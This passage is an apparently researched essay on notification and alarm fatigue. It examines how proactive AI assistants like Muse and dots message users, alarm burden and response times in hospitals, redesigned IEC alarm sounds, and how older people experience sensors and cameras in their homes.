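Companies can easily count how many people open a notification, but that doesn't show how many welcomed it. Someone may open an alert because it looks urgent, find that it isn't, and resent it more than one they ignored. Counting that opened alert as a success would repeat the mistake of the experts in the Lumière study.

The opening rate also leaves out everyone who has switched the alerts off. Suppose an alert reaches 1,000 people and 100 open it, a rate of 10%. The company starts sending more alerts, and 400 of the people who never open them turn them off. The next alert reaches 600 people, the same 100 open it, and the rate rises to almost 17%. Nobody likes the alerts any better, and 400 people disliked them enough to turn them off, but the higher rate looks like a success.

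Counting how many people turn off notifications for each message sent would correct part of this. It would still miss people who are annoyed but leave them on, and it can't show which of many apps tired them. A fairer test would randomly assign some people to get fewer notifications and compare how whole days feel, as Fitz and colleagues did. That takes much more work than checking an opening rate, and if the problem is the total number of notifications, an experiment by one app can change only a small part of it.

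### Assistants that message first

In the autumn of 2026, two large companies launched personal assistants that contact users on their own initiative. Meta released Muse for people aged 18 and over on 8 September, emphasizing safety and privacy, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). Muse can order groceries or phone customer service for the user. ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) reports that its features worry some privacy experts. On 29 September, OpenAI's *Introducing dots* announced agents in ChatGPT that keep working on a user's projects between conversations.

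At first users reached their dots through ChatGPT or workplace chat programs. On 28 October OpenAI began letting some American subscribers exchange text messages with their dots. According to that day's entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the dot will text first "with updates that may be relevant for you". The entry doesn't indicate how relevant an update has to be. According to the same entry, the dot can exchange texts only with its user, and neither the dot nor OpenAI gets access to the user's other text conversations. The entry includes no limit on the number of texts and no quiet hours, though such settings could exist elsewhere in the product.

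OpenAI describes the user's control mostly in terms of what the dot may do. In OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, users choose what it can do by itself, review its work and can pause it at any time. Pausing it to stop too many messages also stops its work. In *Feature request*, a post on OpenAI's forum, Menshu asked for an assistant that writes to the user first, but also wanted quiet hours, frequency settings and a choice of topics.

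Users are more likely to welcome a message about something they asked the assistant to watch for. Sood (2026), in *Your Google Messages chats are getting a ChatGPT upgrade*, gives the example of a user who asks ChatGPT to keep an eye on a product and gets a text when the price drops. That user has already said they want the news. By December OpenAI was also advertising help "before you ask". In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

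Requiring an agent to ask before acting keeps the user in charge and protects their money and accounts. It also adds a notification for each request, which takes the user's attention. Few people would resent a message worth $300, but an agent that finds ten possible savings of $3 would have to ask ten times. The agent could ask less often by collecting small requests into a daily batch, or by letting the user approve a whole category in advance.

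Pulse, an earlier OpenAI feature, offers users suggestions based on what ChatGPT knows about them. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* warns that some will "miss the mark", such as tips for a project the user has already finished. To help Pulse improve, users can rate a suggestion with a thumbs up or down, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse* says they can review and delete their ratings. But OpenAI can't tell from a thumbs down whether the suggestion was wrong, came at a bad time or was one of too many.

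There is little evidence yet of how users feel about messages from these assistants. In *Profoundly Proactive*, Siegler (2026) writes that both Muse and dots struck a good balance in his early testing, with useful prompts such as a reminder to answer an email before its deadline. He is an investor who writes about technology for a living, so he is probably more patient with new products than most people. He expects users to turn an assistant off if it contacts them too often or seems to know too much.

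Siegler also thinks messages help the companies keep their customers, because many people try an assistant once and then can't think what else to ask. He credits Instinct, a start-up, with contacting users from the beginning to tell them what its service could do. These messages may be useful, but they benefit the company even when the user doesn't need them, and a company that counts its own gain as part of the benefit will send too many.

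An assistant that can see a person's email, calendar and messages could also reduce the number of notifications they get. Siegler expects assistants to turn the inbox into a short to-do list, and one that did this well would consider all of the day's interruptions, which no single app can do. But the assistant's messages would have to replace the original alerts. If the phone still buzzes for an email and the assistant then sends a text about it, the person gets two notifications instead of one.

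## Alarms in hospital wards

A hospital controls most of the alarms its staff hear. It buys the monitors, chooses their default settings and employs the nurses who respond, so it is better placed than any phone app to manage the total number of interruptions. It also has a stronger reason to interrupt people, because a patient can die if staff miss an alarm. But nurses hear so many alarms that they may respond late or not at all to the few that matter, a problem known as alarm fatigue.

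### How a monitor raises an alarm

A bedside monitor takes readings from sensors on the patient's body, such as electrodes on the chest and a probe that measures oxygen in the blood. Software compares each reading with an upper and a lower limit and looks for abnormal heart rhythms. *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues, 2017) describes the settings in a Dutch neonatal intensive care unit. The monitor averages a baby's oxygen saturation over 10 seconds. If the average falls below 80% and stays there for another 10 seconds, the monitor raises a critical or "red" alarm, which also goes to the handheld devices that nurses carry. The limit for a less urgent "yellow" alarm is 85%. A heart rate below 80 beats a minute sets off a red alarm with no delay.

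*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) describes a hospital where three repeating beeps from a patient monitor mean a crisis, two beeps a warning and one an advisory. The lowest-priority alarms appear only as text on the screen. Some crisis alarms continue until a clinician silences them, and a patient brushing their teeth can set one off.

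Tighter limits and shorter delays catch more emergencies but also produce more needless alarms. Makers and hospitals have good reason to accept the needless ones. Investigators can trace a missed emergency to the alarm setting and ask who chose it, whereas a needless alarm takes a minute of a nurse's time and usually goes unrecorded. Professional standards also encourage alarms. The American standards for anaesthesia monitoring, which the patient-safety foundation APSF quotes, require an audible signal when part of the breathing system becomes disconnected.

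Needless alarms can also contribute to a death, although the connection is harder to see. Drew and colleagues describe a case, reported in the press in 2010, in which a patient's heart stopped after several low heart rate alarms. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing the alarms, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

The default settings at Drew's own hospital show a preference for sensitivity. The manufacturer had set the monitors to give only a silent text message for several conditions, including atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and accelerated ventricular rhythm (a fairly slow abnormal rhythm). The hospital made both audible, although guidelines call for no treatment of the second. It also lowered the upper limit for heart rate from 150 to 130. For one patient with persistent atrial fibrillation and an average heart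 rate of 130 to 135, the monitor produced 15,433 high heart rate alarms and 15,296 atrial fibrillation alarms during a six-day stay. The nurses could have raised this patient's limit and silenced the atrial fibrillation alarm, but did not. The hospital did reduce some noise by changing the alarm for very short runs of rapid heartbeats from a crisis alarm to a single beep.

### A month of alarms in five units

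Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm in the five adult intensive care units of the University of California, San Francisco medical centre in March 2013. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients. Their monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms, about 85% of them silent messages. The other 381,560 made a sound, which works out to 187 a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes. A nurse with two patients would hear twice as many, not counting alarms from other patients.

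Four nurse researchers then checked all 12,671 alarms for six types of abnormal heart rhythm, comparing them with the patient's other signals and records. An alarm for a stopped heart was false, for example, if the patient's blood pressure had not dropped at the same time. They judged 88.8% of the alarms false. One patient, whose heartbeat signal was weak in most of the electrode readings, produced 45% of all the alarms checked. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were too.

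A true alarm may also need no response. Of 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a potentially fatal fast rhythm, 502 were true. One patient accounted for 334 of those, and an implanted device ended each episode by itself. Only 12 of the other 168 lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening.

### False alarms and needless alarms

A false alarm reports something that is not happening, while a non-actionable alarm, whether true or false, needs no response from staff. The rates of the two can differ widely, as Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) found in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*. They filmed patients' rooms in an American children's hospital and classified 2,445 alarms about patients' conditions. They counted an alarm as actionable if it led, or should have led,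 to treatment or a bedside consultation.

| Alarm | Intensive care: correct | Intensive care: actionable | General ward: correct | General ward: actionable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen saturation | 82.7% | 38.6% | 24.4% | 1.9% |
| Heart rate | 95.4% | 1.0% | 87.2% | 0.0% |
| Breathing rate | 80.8% | 13.5% | 48.1% | 1.0% |
| All types | 75.6% | 12.9% | 38.9% | 1.0% |

In intensive care, 24% of the alarms were false, but 87% were non-actionable. Better sensors would prevent very few of the heart rate alarms, which were nearly always correct but hardly ever useful.

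The meaning of "actionable" varies as well. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues, 2025) adapts an international standard that counts an alarm as actionable only if staff must intervene to counteract a physical decline. Examining the patient or putting a sensor back in place does not count. The paper cites earlier studies in which fewer than 23% of intensive care alarms were actionable. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine, Goel and colleagues, 2016) found shares from under 1% to 26% in adult intensive care and from 20% to 36% on adult wards. These figures neither contradict nor confirm Drew's 88.8%, which is the share of false alarms among six types of heart rhythm alarm.

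Nurses may use "actionable" differently again. Sowan, Tarriela and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses' Perceptions and Practices Toward Clinical Alarms*, surveyed all 39 nurses in a Texan intensive care unit. Nearly all said nuisance alarms were frequent, yet about half agreed that nearly all alarms were actionable, meaning the nurse had to respond and do something. Both answers make sense if silencing a false alarm counts as doing something.

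The actionable share also gives some indication of the burden a hospital is willing to impose. By Horvitz's break-even rule, if 1% of alarms are actionable, sounding them all is worthwhile only if catching one such event is worth at least 99 times the burden of a needless alarm. In intensive care, where 12.9% are actionable, the ratio is about 7. Either ratio is easy to defend if the event might kill the patient. But this calculation assumes that a nurse comes whenever an alarm sounds. If needless alarms make nurses slower to answer the others, even a hospital that ignored its nurses' comfort should want fewer alarms.

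### Whether needless alarms slow nurses down

When an alarm is usually false, people in laboratory experiments quickly learn to ignore it or respond more slowly. Bonafide and colleagues looked for the same effect in their films. They timed how long a nurse took to enter the room, or look in through a window or door, after a potentially critical alarm that sounded when no clinician was present. They compared this time with the number of non-actionable alarms the same patient had produced in the previous two hours.

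In intensive care, the median response took 1.6 minutes after fewer than 30 such alarms, 6.3 minutes after 30 to 79, and 16 minutes after 80 or more. On the ward, the medians for the same groups were 9.8, 11.6 and 8.3 minutes, so the typical response was fastest in the noisiest group. But the slowest responses were much slower in that group. Nurses answered three-quarters of the alarms within 17.8 minutes in the quietest group and within 57.6 minutes in the noisiest. The noisiest groups included only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward.

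The sample of 36 nurses was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill each patient was. A nurse has good reason not to hurry to a patient who has set off alarms all morning by wriggling, and a nurse busy with another child may both miss the chance to fix a loose sensor and arrive late. The nurses also knew about the cameras, and four said they had responded faster because of them.

A larger study by the same group, described in Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), did adjust for such factors, and the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours no longer affected response time. The group filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 children, and only 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable. The median response time was 3.5 minutes when a nurse had one patient and 10.6 minutes when the nurse had more than two. It was 1.2 minutes for alarms signalling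 a lethal heart rhythm and 10.4 minutes for other alarms. Nurses also responded faster to patients who had already had an alarm that needed intervention.

These results suggest that nurses estimate how likely an alarm is to be serious and ration their time accordingly. The results don't rule out fatigue, since two hours may be the wrong period over which to measure it. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that responses became 15% slower with each hour of a shift, and that Bonafide's group thought years of exposure might matter more than the last few hours. Nurses in their first year responded in 4.4 minutes and the rest in 8.8, which fits this idea, but experienced nurses may also be better at recognising which alarms can wait.

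To compare what nurses said with what they did, Joshi and colleagues gave a questionnaire to 56 nurses in the Dutch neonatal unit and filmed the doors of ten babies' rooms for 2,369 hours. When no nurse was in the room, one arrived within 90 seconds after 26% of critical alarms. In the questionnaire, only 23% of nurses said they went to the room immediately. Most said they first looked at their handheld device and considered what they knew about the baby.

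Ignoring an alarm was often sensible. Half of the low-oxygen alarms that sounded with no nurse present lasted 10 seconds or less, and the nurses who did come took a median of 55 seconds, so many alarms had stopped before anyone could have reached the room. The nurses considered most critical alarms clinically relevant, and they wanted to keep the yellow alarms even though they typically did not respond to them. They said alarms interfered with their other work, but did not feel they received more than they could handle in a shift. A designer who assumed every ignored alarm was unwelcome would remove information these nurses use.

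None of these studies varied the number of alarms at random, so they cannot show that needless alarms cause slow responses. They also measure how quickly a nurse appears at the door, and a nurse who checks a screen and correctly decides to stay away looks the same on film as one who didn't notice the alarm. Researchers could separate the two by randomly assigning some patients to wider alarm limits and comparing how quickly nurses respond to the same serious events in both groups.

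Nurses' own accounts are stronger evidence that alarms are a burden. In Sowan's survey, 38 of 39 nurses agreed that nuisance alarms disrupt care, and as many agreed that such alarms lead staff to turn alarms off inappropriately. In a national survey of more than 4,000 American clinicians and other hospital staff, 71% agreed with the first statement and 78% with the second. Sowan's Texan unit had installed new monitors ten weeks before the survey, but only one nurse agreed that newer systems had solved most of the old problems. Another wrote that the central monitor's constant noise gave her "a huge headache". Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*, interviewed 20 nurses and nurse managers in Beijing. One manager said she felt uneasy until she had cleared an alarm, even when others left the brief ones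 to stop by themselves, and a study of response times would not detect that unease.

### Reminders in medical records software

Doctors get a different kind of alert when they prescribe a drug or open a patient's record. The software may warn that two medicines interact, or remind the doctor that the patient is due for a test. The doctor can accept or override the advice, and the software records the response.

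In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (2017), Jessica Ancker and colleagues used such records to test two explanations of alert fatigue. Clinicians might have too much to sort through at once, or they might gradually stop noticing an alert they have seen many times. The study covered 112 primary care clinicians over three and a half years. About a quarter of the drug alerts and a third of the reminders were ones the clinician had already received for the same patient that year.

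Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received during the same visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. If clinicians were growing used to the reminders, acceptance of a new one should have fallen over time after the software introduced it, but it did not. The first explanation therefore fits better, though this study too was observational. Patients who need more reminders are probably more complicated, and their doctors may have had good reasons to put some of the reminders off.

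If the problem is that doctors have too many warnings to sort through, removing repeated reminders should help more than making warnings more striking. A repeated reminder gives the doctor almost no new information, but the doctor still has to read and dismiss it.

### The alarm melodies

IEC 60601-1-8 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's safety standard for medical alarms. Manufacturers do not have to follow it, but they like to show that they do. From 2006 the standard included a short melody for each of eight categories, such as oxygen, ventilation, temperature and power failure, so that a nurse could hear what was wrong without looking at the screen.

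All eight urgent melodies had the same rhythm, three notes followed by two, and lay within the same octave. The temperature alarm went up the scale, C-D-E then F-G, and the ventilation alarm went C-A-F then A-F. Medical devices had poor loudspeakers at the time, which limited the choice of sounds, but according to *Improved pointer in auditory alarms enhances response accuracy*, the melodies were more alike than the technology required.

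The IEC adopted the melodies without testing them as heavily as it later tested their replacements. *Responding to clinical alarms in unfolding simulated clinical scenarios* (Edworthy, Talbot and Martin, 2025) recounts that when researchers did test the melodies, people found them very hard to learn and remember. One of the original developers joined the calls for change. Clinicians have trouble with alarm sounds in general. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* (Fernandes, Miles and Lucena, 2020) cites research in which operating room staff could identify only 10 to 15 of the 26 alarms in their room, and intensive care nurses 9 to 14 of 23.

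In this documented case, designers misjudged what listeners could learn rather than how much the alarms would bother them. The two are connected, because a nurse who can't identify an alarm has to stop and find out what it means. *For if the trumpet give an uncertain sound* (Block, 2008) lists difficulty determining what is alarming among the distractions that impede patient care. Many nurses never got the chance to learn the melodies, since devices commonly played the standard's general alarm for every problem.

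In 2020 the IEC replaced the melodies with "auditory icons", sounds that resemble the problem they signal. The ventilation alarm is the sound of a person breathing, the oxygen alarm is a bubbling sound, and the power failure alarm is the sound of a power saw failing to start. A second sound indicates urgency, with one note for low, three for medium and ten for high, according to *Re-Sounding Alarms*. The developers tested the icons extensively, and AAMI's *Alarm Sounds Review* (2018) offered the final recordings to outside institutions that wanted to run their own tests.

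Edworthy and colleagues compared three of the icons with three variants of the old general alarm. Their 83 volunteers, mostly women of about 20, identified alarms while doing a memory task on a computer. Those who heard the icons identified 10.5 to 10.9 alarms correctly on average, apparently out of 12, and took about 2.9 seconds. Those who heard the variants of the old alarm identified 9.5 to 9.7 and took 3.4 to 3.8 seconds. The volunteers were not clinicians, and Edworthy led the project that created the icons. The advantage seems modest, but telling three sounds apart is easier than telling apart the dozens on a ward.

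Accuracy and speed do not measure how it feels to hear the breathing and bubbling sounds hundreds of times in a shift or, as a patient, to try to sleep next to them. The committee decided against spoken alarms partly because patients and visitors would understand them. Manufacturers have been slow to adopt the new sounds, and Edworthy and colleagues think one reason is that clinicians expect alarms to sound the way they always have.

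### Reducing the number of alarms

The simplest way to reduce alarms is to widen the limits that trigger them. Paine and colleagues describe a randomised trial in a post-surgery recovery room, where staff set the lower oxygen limit at either 90% or 85%. The lower setting produced 61% fewer alarms but significantly more real episodes of low oxygen, presumably because some of the alarms it removed would have alerted nurses to falling levels earlier.

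The trial's researchers also calculated that keeping the limit at 90% and adding a 15-second delay would have reduced the number of alarms by a similar amount, at the risk of detecting a sudden, severe drop later. Delays work because most alarms are short. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) reports 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan neonatal unit, of which 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. A further 30-second delay would have silenced nearly all of those. But Joshi and colleagues cite evidence linking low-oxygen episodes of more than a minute to death and disability in very premature babies, so in some emergencies the delay would have used up half the time available to respond.

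Several other hospitals tried different combinations of changes, including wider limits, delays, new alarm priorities and daily electrode changes. Paine and colleagues found that alarms usually fell and that most hospitals that checked for harm found none. One hospital that monitored all its patients with wide limits and delays had only four alarms per patient per day, and fewer emergency rescues than before. Because each hospital made several changes at once, it is impossible to tell which of them helped. Serious events are also rare enough that a small study could easily miss an increase.

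Nurses can adjust the limits for each patient instead, if the hospital lets them. In *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* (Lu, Kuo and colleagues, 2024), intensive care nurses in Taipei said that they followed the standard settings at first and learned with experience to widen them for stable patients. At the children's hospital where Bonafide and colleagues made their first films, nurses heard the alarms all day but needed an order from a doctor, who was usually elsewhere, to change the limits. In Sowan's survey, 56% of the nurses said that setting the limits was too complicated.

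Training nurses seems to reduce false alarms, but the evidence is weak. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (2021), after nurses attended workshops, the number of alarms fell from 694 to 522 and the share that were false fell from 79.5% to 48.9%. Those percentages mean that true alarms rose from about 141 to 262. Training nurses to prevent false alarms shouldn't nearly double the number of true ones, so the patients were probably different in the two periods.

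Software could also estimate how likely an alarm is to be false. A program by Fernandes and colleagues does this using the sensor's battery, the age of its electrodes, and whether the patient has just moved or turned over. Nurses still get every alarm, but the program can label it with the estimated probability. This lets nurses decide for themselves but doesn't reduce the noise. Fernandes and colleagues tested the program only on simulated patients, and they simply gave the four factors equal weight.

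A filter trained on real alarms would need examples labelled by whether the alarm mattered. No public dataset has these labels, so Klopfenstein and colleagues wrote rules for labelling alarms automatically from the records of a large Berlin hospital, whose intensive care units had logged more than 13 million alarms. The rules label an alarm actionable if staff increased the patient's breathing support or changed a relevant medication within a set time afterwards.

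This method saves a great deal of work, but it can mislabel alarms that staff miss. If an exhausted nurse misses an alarm that needed treatment, no treatment follows, and the rules label the alarm non-actionable. A filter trained on those labels could learn to suppress the alarms that tired staff overlook. Bonafide and colleagues avoided this by having reviewers watch the films and count alarms that should have led to treatment, but that is far too slow for 13 million alarms. A hospital could have reviewers check a small random sample this way to find out how often the automatic labels are wrong.

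Klopfenstein and colleagues write that nobody knows whether fewer non-actionable alarms would reduce alarm fatigue, so even a filter that removed only those alarms might not help. Their hospital has developed a questionnaire that measures fatigue directly, by asking staff about their stress from alarms and how they cope with it, but by 2025 no trial of a way to reduce alarms had used it.

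## Sensors and cameras in older people's homes

Many older people now live with monitoring at home, which may run for years, unlike hospital monitoring, which ends when the patient goes home. The alarms usually go to someone else, so the person at home is troubled mostly by being watched.

The simplest systems use motion sensors, which detect a warm body moving through a room, and contact sensors, which register when someone opens a door or the fridge. Radar detectors can recognise a fall without taking a picture. Wristbands and chest patches record movement and heart rate. Cameras let a relative look into a room remotely, though some show the person only as a silhouette. When the person goes out, location trackers show their whereabouts on a relative's phone.

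A system without a camera can still reveal a lot about a person. *Evaluation of 1-Year in-Home Monitoring Technology* (Pais, Buluschek and colleagues, 2020) describes a Swiss system with motion sensors in the living room, bedroom, kitchen and bathroom, contact sensors on the fridge and front door, and a sensor under the mattress. When a person's routine changed, the system emailed their nurses a report with a graph of the week. It detected 76 such changes during the study, including 24 in how often someone used the toilet, and a nurse visited after every change.

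Older people often do not choose the systems that monitor them. Yu, Huang and Yang (2023), in *Long-Term Adoption or Abandonment of Smart Technology*, interviewed 26 older users in the Chinese city of Nanjing, where the government buys devices and distributes them as a welfare benefit. Only three had learned about the technology from the internet, and the others had heard of it from health workers, relatives, friends or a community centre. Berridge and Wetle (2019), in *Why older adults and their children disagree about in-home surveillance technology*, report that the first outside payer to cover remote monitoring at home in the United States was Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. They add that the older people living alone who are candidates for it are overwhelmingly women.

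### What engineers mean by "unobtrusive"

In their review of monitoring systems, *Technological Solutions for Social Isolation Monitoring of the Elderly*, Bouaziz, Brulin and Campo (2022) write that small, cheap, wireless sensors allow monitoring to be "unobtrusive, non-intrusive, and highly effective". They prefer fixed sensors to wearables because they need no contact, and advise putting them where residents will soon stop noticing them. They leave out systems with cameras for privacy reasons. But when they call a motion sensor non-intrusive, they mostly mean that the resident doesn't have to wear it, operate it or look at it.

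In *Elderly Perception on the Internet of Things-Based Integrated Smart-Home System*, Jo, Ma and Cha (2021) had older South Korean women wear a monitoring wristband for a day. Five of them found it a nuisance, for example while washing up or showering. They also disliked having to charge it.

Hensel, Demiris and Courtney defined obtrusiveness much more broadly in 2006. For them it is "a summary evaluation by the user" of features or effects that the user finds undesirable and that stand out physically or psychologically. They grouped these into eight dimensions:

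| Dimension | What a user may object to |
|---|---|
| Physical | Discomfort, noise, or an object that is in the way or looks out of place |
| Usability | A device that is hard to use or takes up time |
| Privacy | Exposure of personal information, or intrusion into the home |
| Function | Breakdowns, wrong measurements, or no apparent use |
| Human interaction | Fewer visits, no human response in an emergency, or harm to relationships |
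| Self-concept | Embarrassment, or a reminder of lost independence |
| Routine | Interference with daily activities, or new rituals |
| Sustainability | Cost, and worries about future needs |

A hidden motion sensor avoids most of the physical and usability problems, but users may still find it obtrusive because of how it affects their privacy, human interaction and self-concept. Since this definition makes obtrusiveness the user's own judgment, a manufacturer can't establish that a device is unobtrusive by describing how it works. The framework doesn't specify how much each dimension matters. Hensel and colleagues called for research on which factors most affect whether people adopt and use such devices, and *Telecare, obtrusiveness, acceptance and use* examines that question with data from two sites in England.

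People may also be mistaken about what a sensor can record. Jo and colleagues put receivers on the women's ceilings to track the wristbands, and explained that these did not record sound or video. Two women worried anyway. One thought a receiver might be monitoring her posture while she changed her clothes. An engineer who knew that the device couldn't do this might well have judged it not intrusive at all.

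### Mothers and their adult children

Relatives know the person, so they might judge the burden better than an engineer can. To compare relatives' judgments with those of older people, Berridge and Wetle recruited 18 American women who received Meals on Wheels, which delivers food to people who need help to keep living at home. The women lived alone, were 77 on average and had several chronic illnesses, but the service invited only clients who showed no signs of cognitive decline. Ten of them had a son or daughter who also took part, and the comparison uses only these ten pairs.

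Berridge interviewed everyone separately. She described a location tracker, a set of activity sensors and a web camera that runs all day, and asked each person to explain each device back to her. She then asked what they thought of each device for Theresa, an invented older woman, and for themselves. She also showed them seven cards, one at a time, and asked how each device would affect safety, independence, privacy, freedom, the relationship with the family member, social life and self-esteem. The children answered the same questions about their mothers.

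Six of the ten mothers and seven of the ten children were open to using location tracking, now or in the future. Three mothers and six children were open to activity sensors, and one mother and seven children were open to cameras. Whenever a pair disagreed about a device, the child was in favour and the mother against.

Both generations described privacy in much the same way, as being able to live as one likes without others watching. The mothers could say what they would lose, and one said she would be afraid to go to the refrigerator for food she wasn't supposed to eat. Most had some concern about romantic relationships, including with other women, that they might not want to tell their children about. A woman who rejected the activity sensors told Berridge at the end of the interview that she was in love.

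All ten children in Berridge and Wetle's study also expected that their mother would not understand what the devices did, but every mother had explained all three devices correctly. Seven children thought it wasn't important for their mother to understand fully. One daughter said her mother didn't need details about a camera because they would make it seem "too imposing". Nine of the ten children were confident that they could talk their mother into accepting monitoring.

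### Misjudgment or conflict of interest

The children were clearly wrong about what their mothers could understand. The camera figures are harder to interpret because they measure what each person wanted, and a child can want a camera while knowing how the mother feels about it. One child said, "My mother would hate that, and I would love it." Berridge, Porwal and colleagues (2022) point out in *Control Matters in Elder Care Technology* that the risks and benefits of monitoring fall differently on parents and children. A camera relieves the child's worry but reduces the mother's privacy, and a better estimate of her feelings would not remove that conflict.

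Some children did misjudge their mothers' actual feelings. Three who were already considering a camera said it would have no effect on their mother's privacy, but their mothers strongly opposed cameras, mainly because of privacy. This is the stronger grade of evidence because each child is matched with their own mother, but it comes from only three families. Self-interest may have influenced the children's answers, as it may have influenced the observers in Fogarty's office study, since someone who wants to install a camera has a reason to believe it will do no harm.

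A larger study could distinguish misjudgment from disagreement by collecting three ratings: how intrusive the mother finds the camera, how intrusive her child expects her to find it, and how much the child wants it. Suppose the mother rates its intrusiveness 9 out of 10. If her son predicted 8 and still wants the camera, he has judged her reaction well but disagrees with her about what to do. A prediction of 2 would mean he had misjudged her, and he might change his mind if she told him how she felt.

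Nobody tested whether the nine confident children could persuade their mothers. The children may well be right, since older people often depend on their children for help. But Bohns's work on requests suggests that a mother who agreed might still not welcome the camera.

Other adult children are more hesitant. *Distance caregiving using smart home technologies* (2025) reports on interviews in which people without siblings discussed monitoring their parents from afar. One thought relatives didn't need privacy from each other, but another compared the monitoring to life in a boarding school, and many would put their parents' wishes first.

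### After a year of monitoring

Berridge and Wetle's participants had never lived with the devices, and people may feel differently once they have. Boise and colleagues (2013) studied older people who had monitoring in their homes. According to Berridge and Wetle's summary, acceptance was high, but 60% of the users had concerns about privacy or information security, and these concerns increased after a year.

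Bouaziz and colleagues cite a study that seems to conflict with this finding. Older people with sensors at home felt safer, and most stopped noticing the sensors after a while. Both findings can be true, because someone can forget about a sensor and still worry more as a year of records builds up.

*I had eyes on me to help me* (2026), a study of people with mild cognitive impairment, distinguishes physical privacy (who can see a person's body or home) from informational privacy (who can obtain and share their data). Many participants were uneasy at first about the device seeing them undressed, but relaxed when they understood that it showed only silhouettes. One 73-year-old man felt that tracking how he walked "steps on your privacy a little", but had no concerns about how the device collected its data. Researchers who ask only about "privacy" can't tell which kind has changed.

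The title of that study comes from a participant who found it reassuring to have "eyes on me to help me". For someone like that, a sensor hidden well enough to forget would lose part of its value.

In a 12-month Swiss evaluation, Pais and colleagues collected opinions from 13 older people, 13 relatives and 20 nurses. All 13 older people thought home sensors could help people continue living at home, and 85% of the relatives agreed. Across all the devices and benefits in the questionnaire, an average of 74% of the older people's answers were favourable, compared with 70% of the relatives' and 60% of the nurses'. Nurses worried about excessive surveillance, extra work and a weaker relationship with their patients. However, more relatives than older people thought the home sensors improved quality of life (nine of 13 compared with seven of 13).

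These ratings come from a small and willing group. The researchers assessed 127 people, of whom 54 refused to take part. Another 52 dropped out before the study began or proved unsuitable, for reasons such as hospital stays and cognitive problems. Of the 21 who enrolled, only 12 completed the year, though the paper reports 13 completed questionnaires. The other nine left because they went into hospital or a care home, which suggests frailty more than dissatisfaction. The 54 refusals are more of a problem, since they probably included the people who would have minded most. *Perceptions About Technologies That Help Community-Dwelling Older Adults Remain at Home*, another study of Swiss home care, found that patients, relatives and professionals widely rejected both cameras and motion detectors as intrusive.

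Pais and colleagues also asked for these opinions only at the end of the year, so their results can't show whether anyone's view changed. Most of the questions were about usefulness and satisfaction, and a person can find a sensor both useful and intrusive. Two authors worked for the company that makes the home sensors.

### Why people give the devices up

Of the 26 people whom Yu and colleagues interviewed in Nanjing, 14 had stopped using their devices. The researchers recruited both current and former users, so this figure doesn't show how common abandonment is. Leaflets promoting the devices typically promised that they would enter people's lives unnoticed. But one former user had a motion monitor that kept flashing red when they got up at night to go to the bathroom. The light was blinding in the dark, which is dangerous as well as annoying for an older person who might fall.

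Another person had a shrill alarm that sometimes went off at random, and secretly switched it off when guests came so that it wouldn't frighten them. A third got a nine o'clock reminder to take their pills. Sometimes they had already taken them, and the reminder made them doubt it. At times they thought they had taken the pills twice.

Hensel's framework covers several of these problems. The red light is a physical problem, and the alarm is both a physical problem and a possible embarrassment. A designer who went through the eight dimensions with a few older people would have had reason to ask about darkness, noise and visitors. The framework also covers one former user's fear that relatives would visit less often once they could check on the person remotely. Even a sensor that worked perfectly could cause that harm, because it would give the family the reassurance they used to get from visiting.

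Some burdens came from the service around the devices. The system set a fixed time for each nursing visit, and one participant had to stay at home with the nurse after the work was done, or the system would record the visit as failed. This person was still using the technology, but as with email alerts, continued use does not prove that people are content.

Abandonment is also a poor measure of intrusiveness, since people give up devices for many reasons. Former users in Nanjing complained about slow replies and about home visits that cost two to three times the normal rate once the free ones ran out. *A review of older adults' acceptance of health monitoring tools* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) cites a survey of 98 older exercisers in Xiamen, China, who had tried wearable devices. Just over half had stopped using them, mainly because they found them impractical or complicated.

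Yu and colleagues did not interview designers or officials, so their study shows what those people failed to prevent, but the leaflets are its only evidence of what they expected. Some participants also had good reason to keep the technology. One would probably tolerate a lot of monitoring, because their system warned of a risk of stroke and the hospital found signs of a temporary interruption of blood flow to the brain.

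### Who may see what, and when

Many older people want monitoring at some times and not at others. Schoenfeld, Trimboli and colleagues (2025), in *Engaging Older Adults to Guide the Development of Passive Home Health Monitoring*, surveyed 112 people aged 50 and over in the New York area and held group discussions with them about sensors that take no pictures. Participants wanted to be able to switch the monitoring on and off, and to limit what their children could see. Some feared that the data would lead to "the talk" with their children. Earlier research cited in the paper found that older people hide difficulties from relatives and doctors because they fear having to leave their homes.

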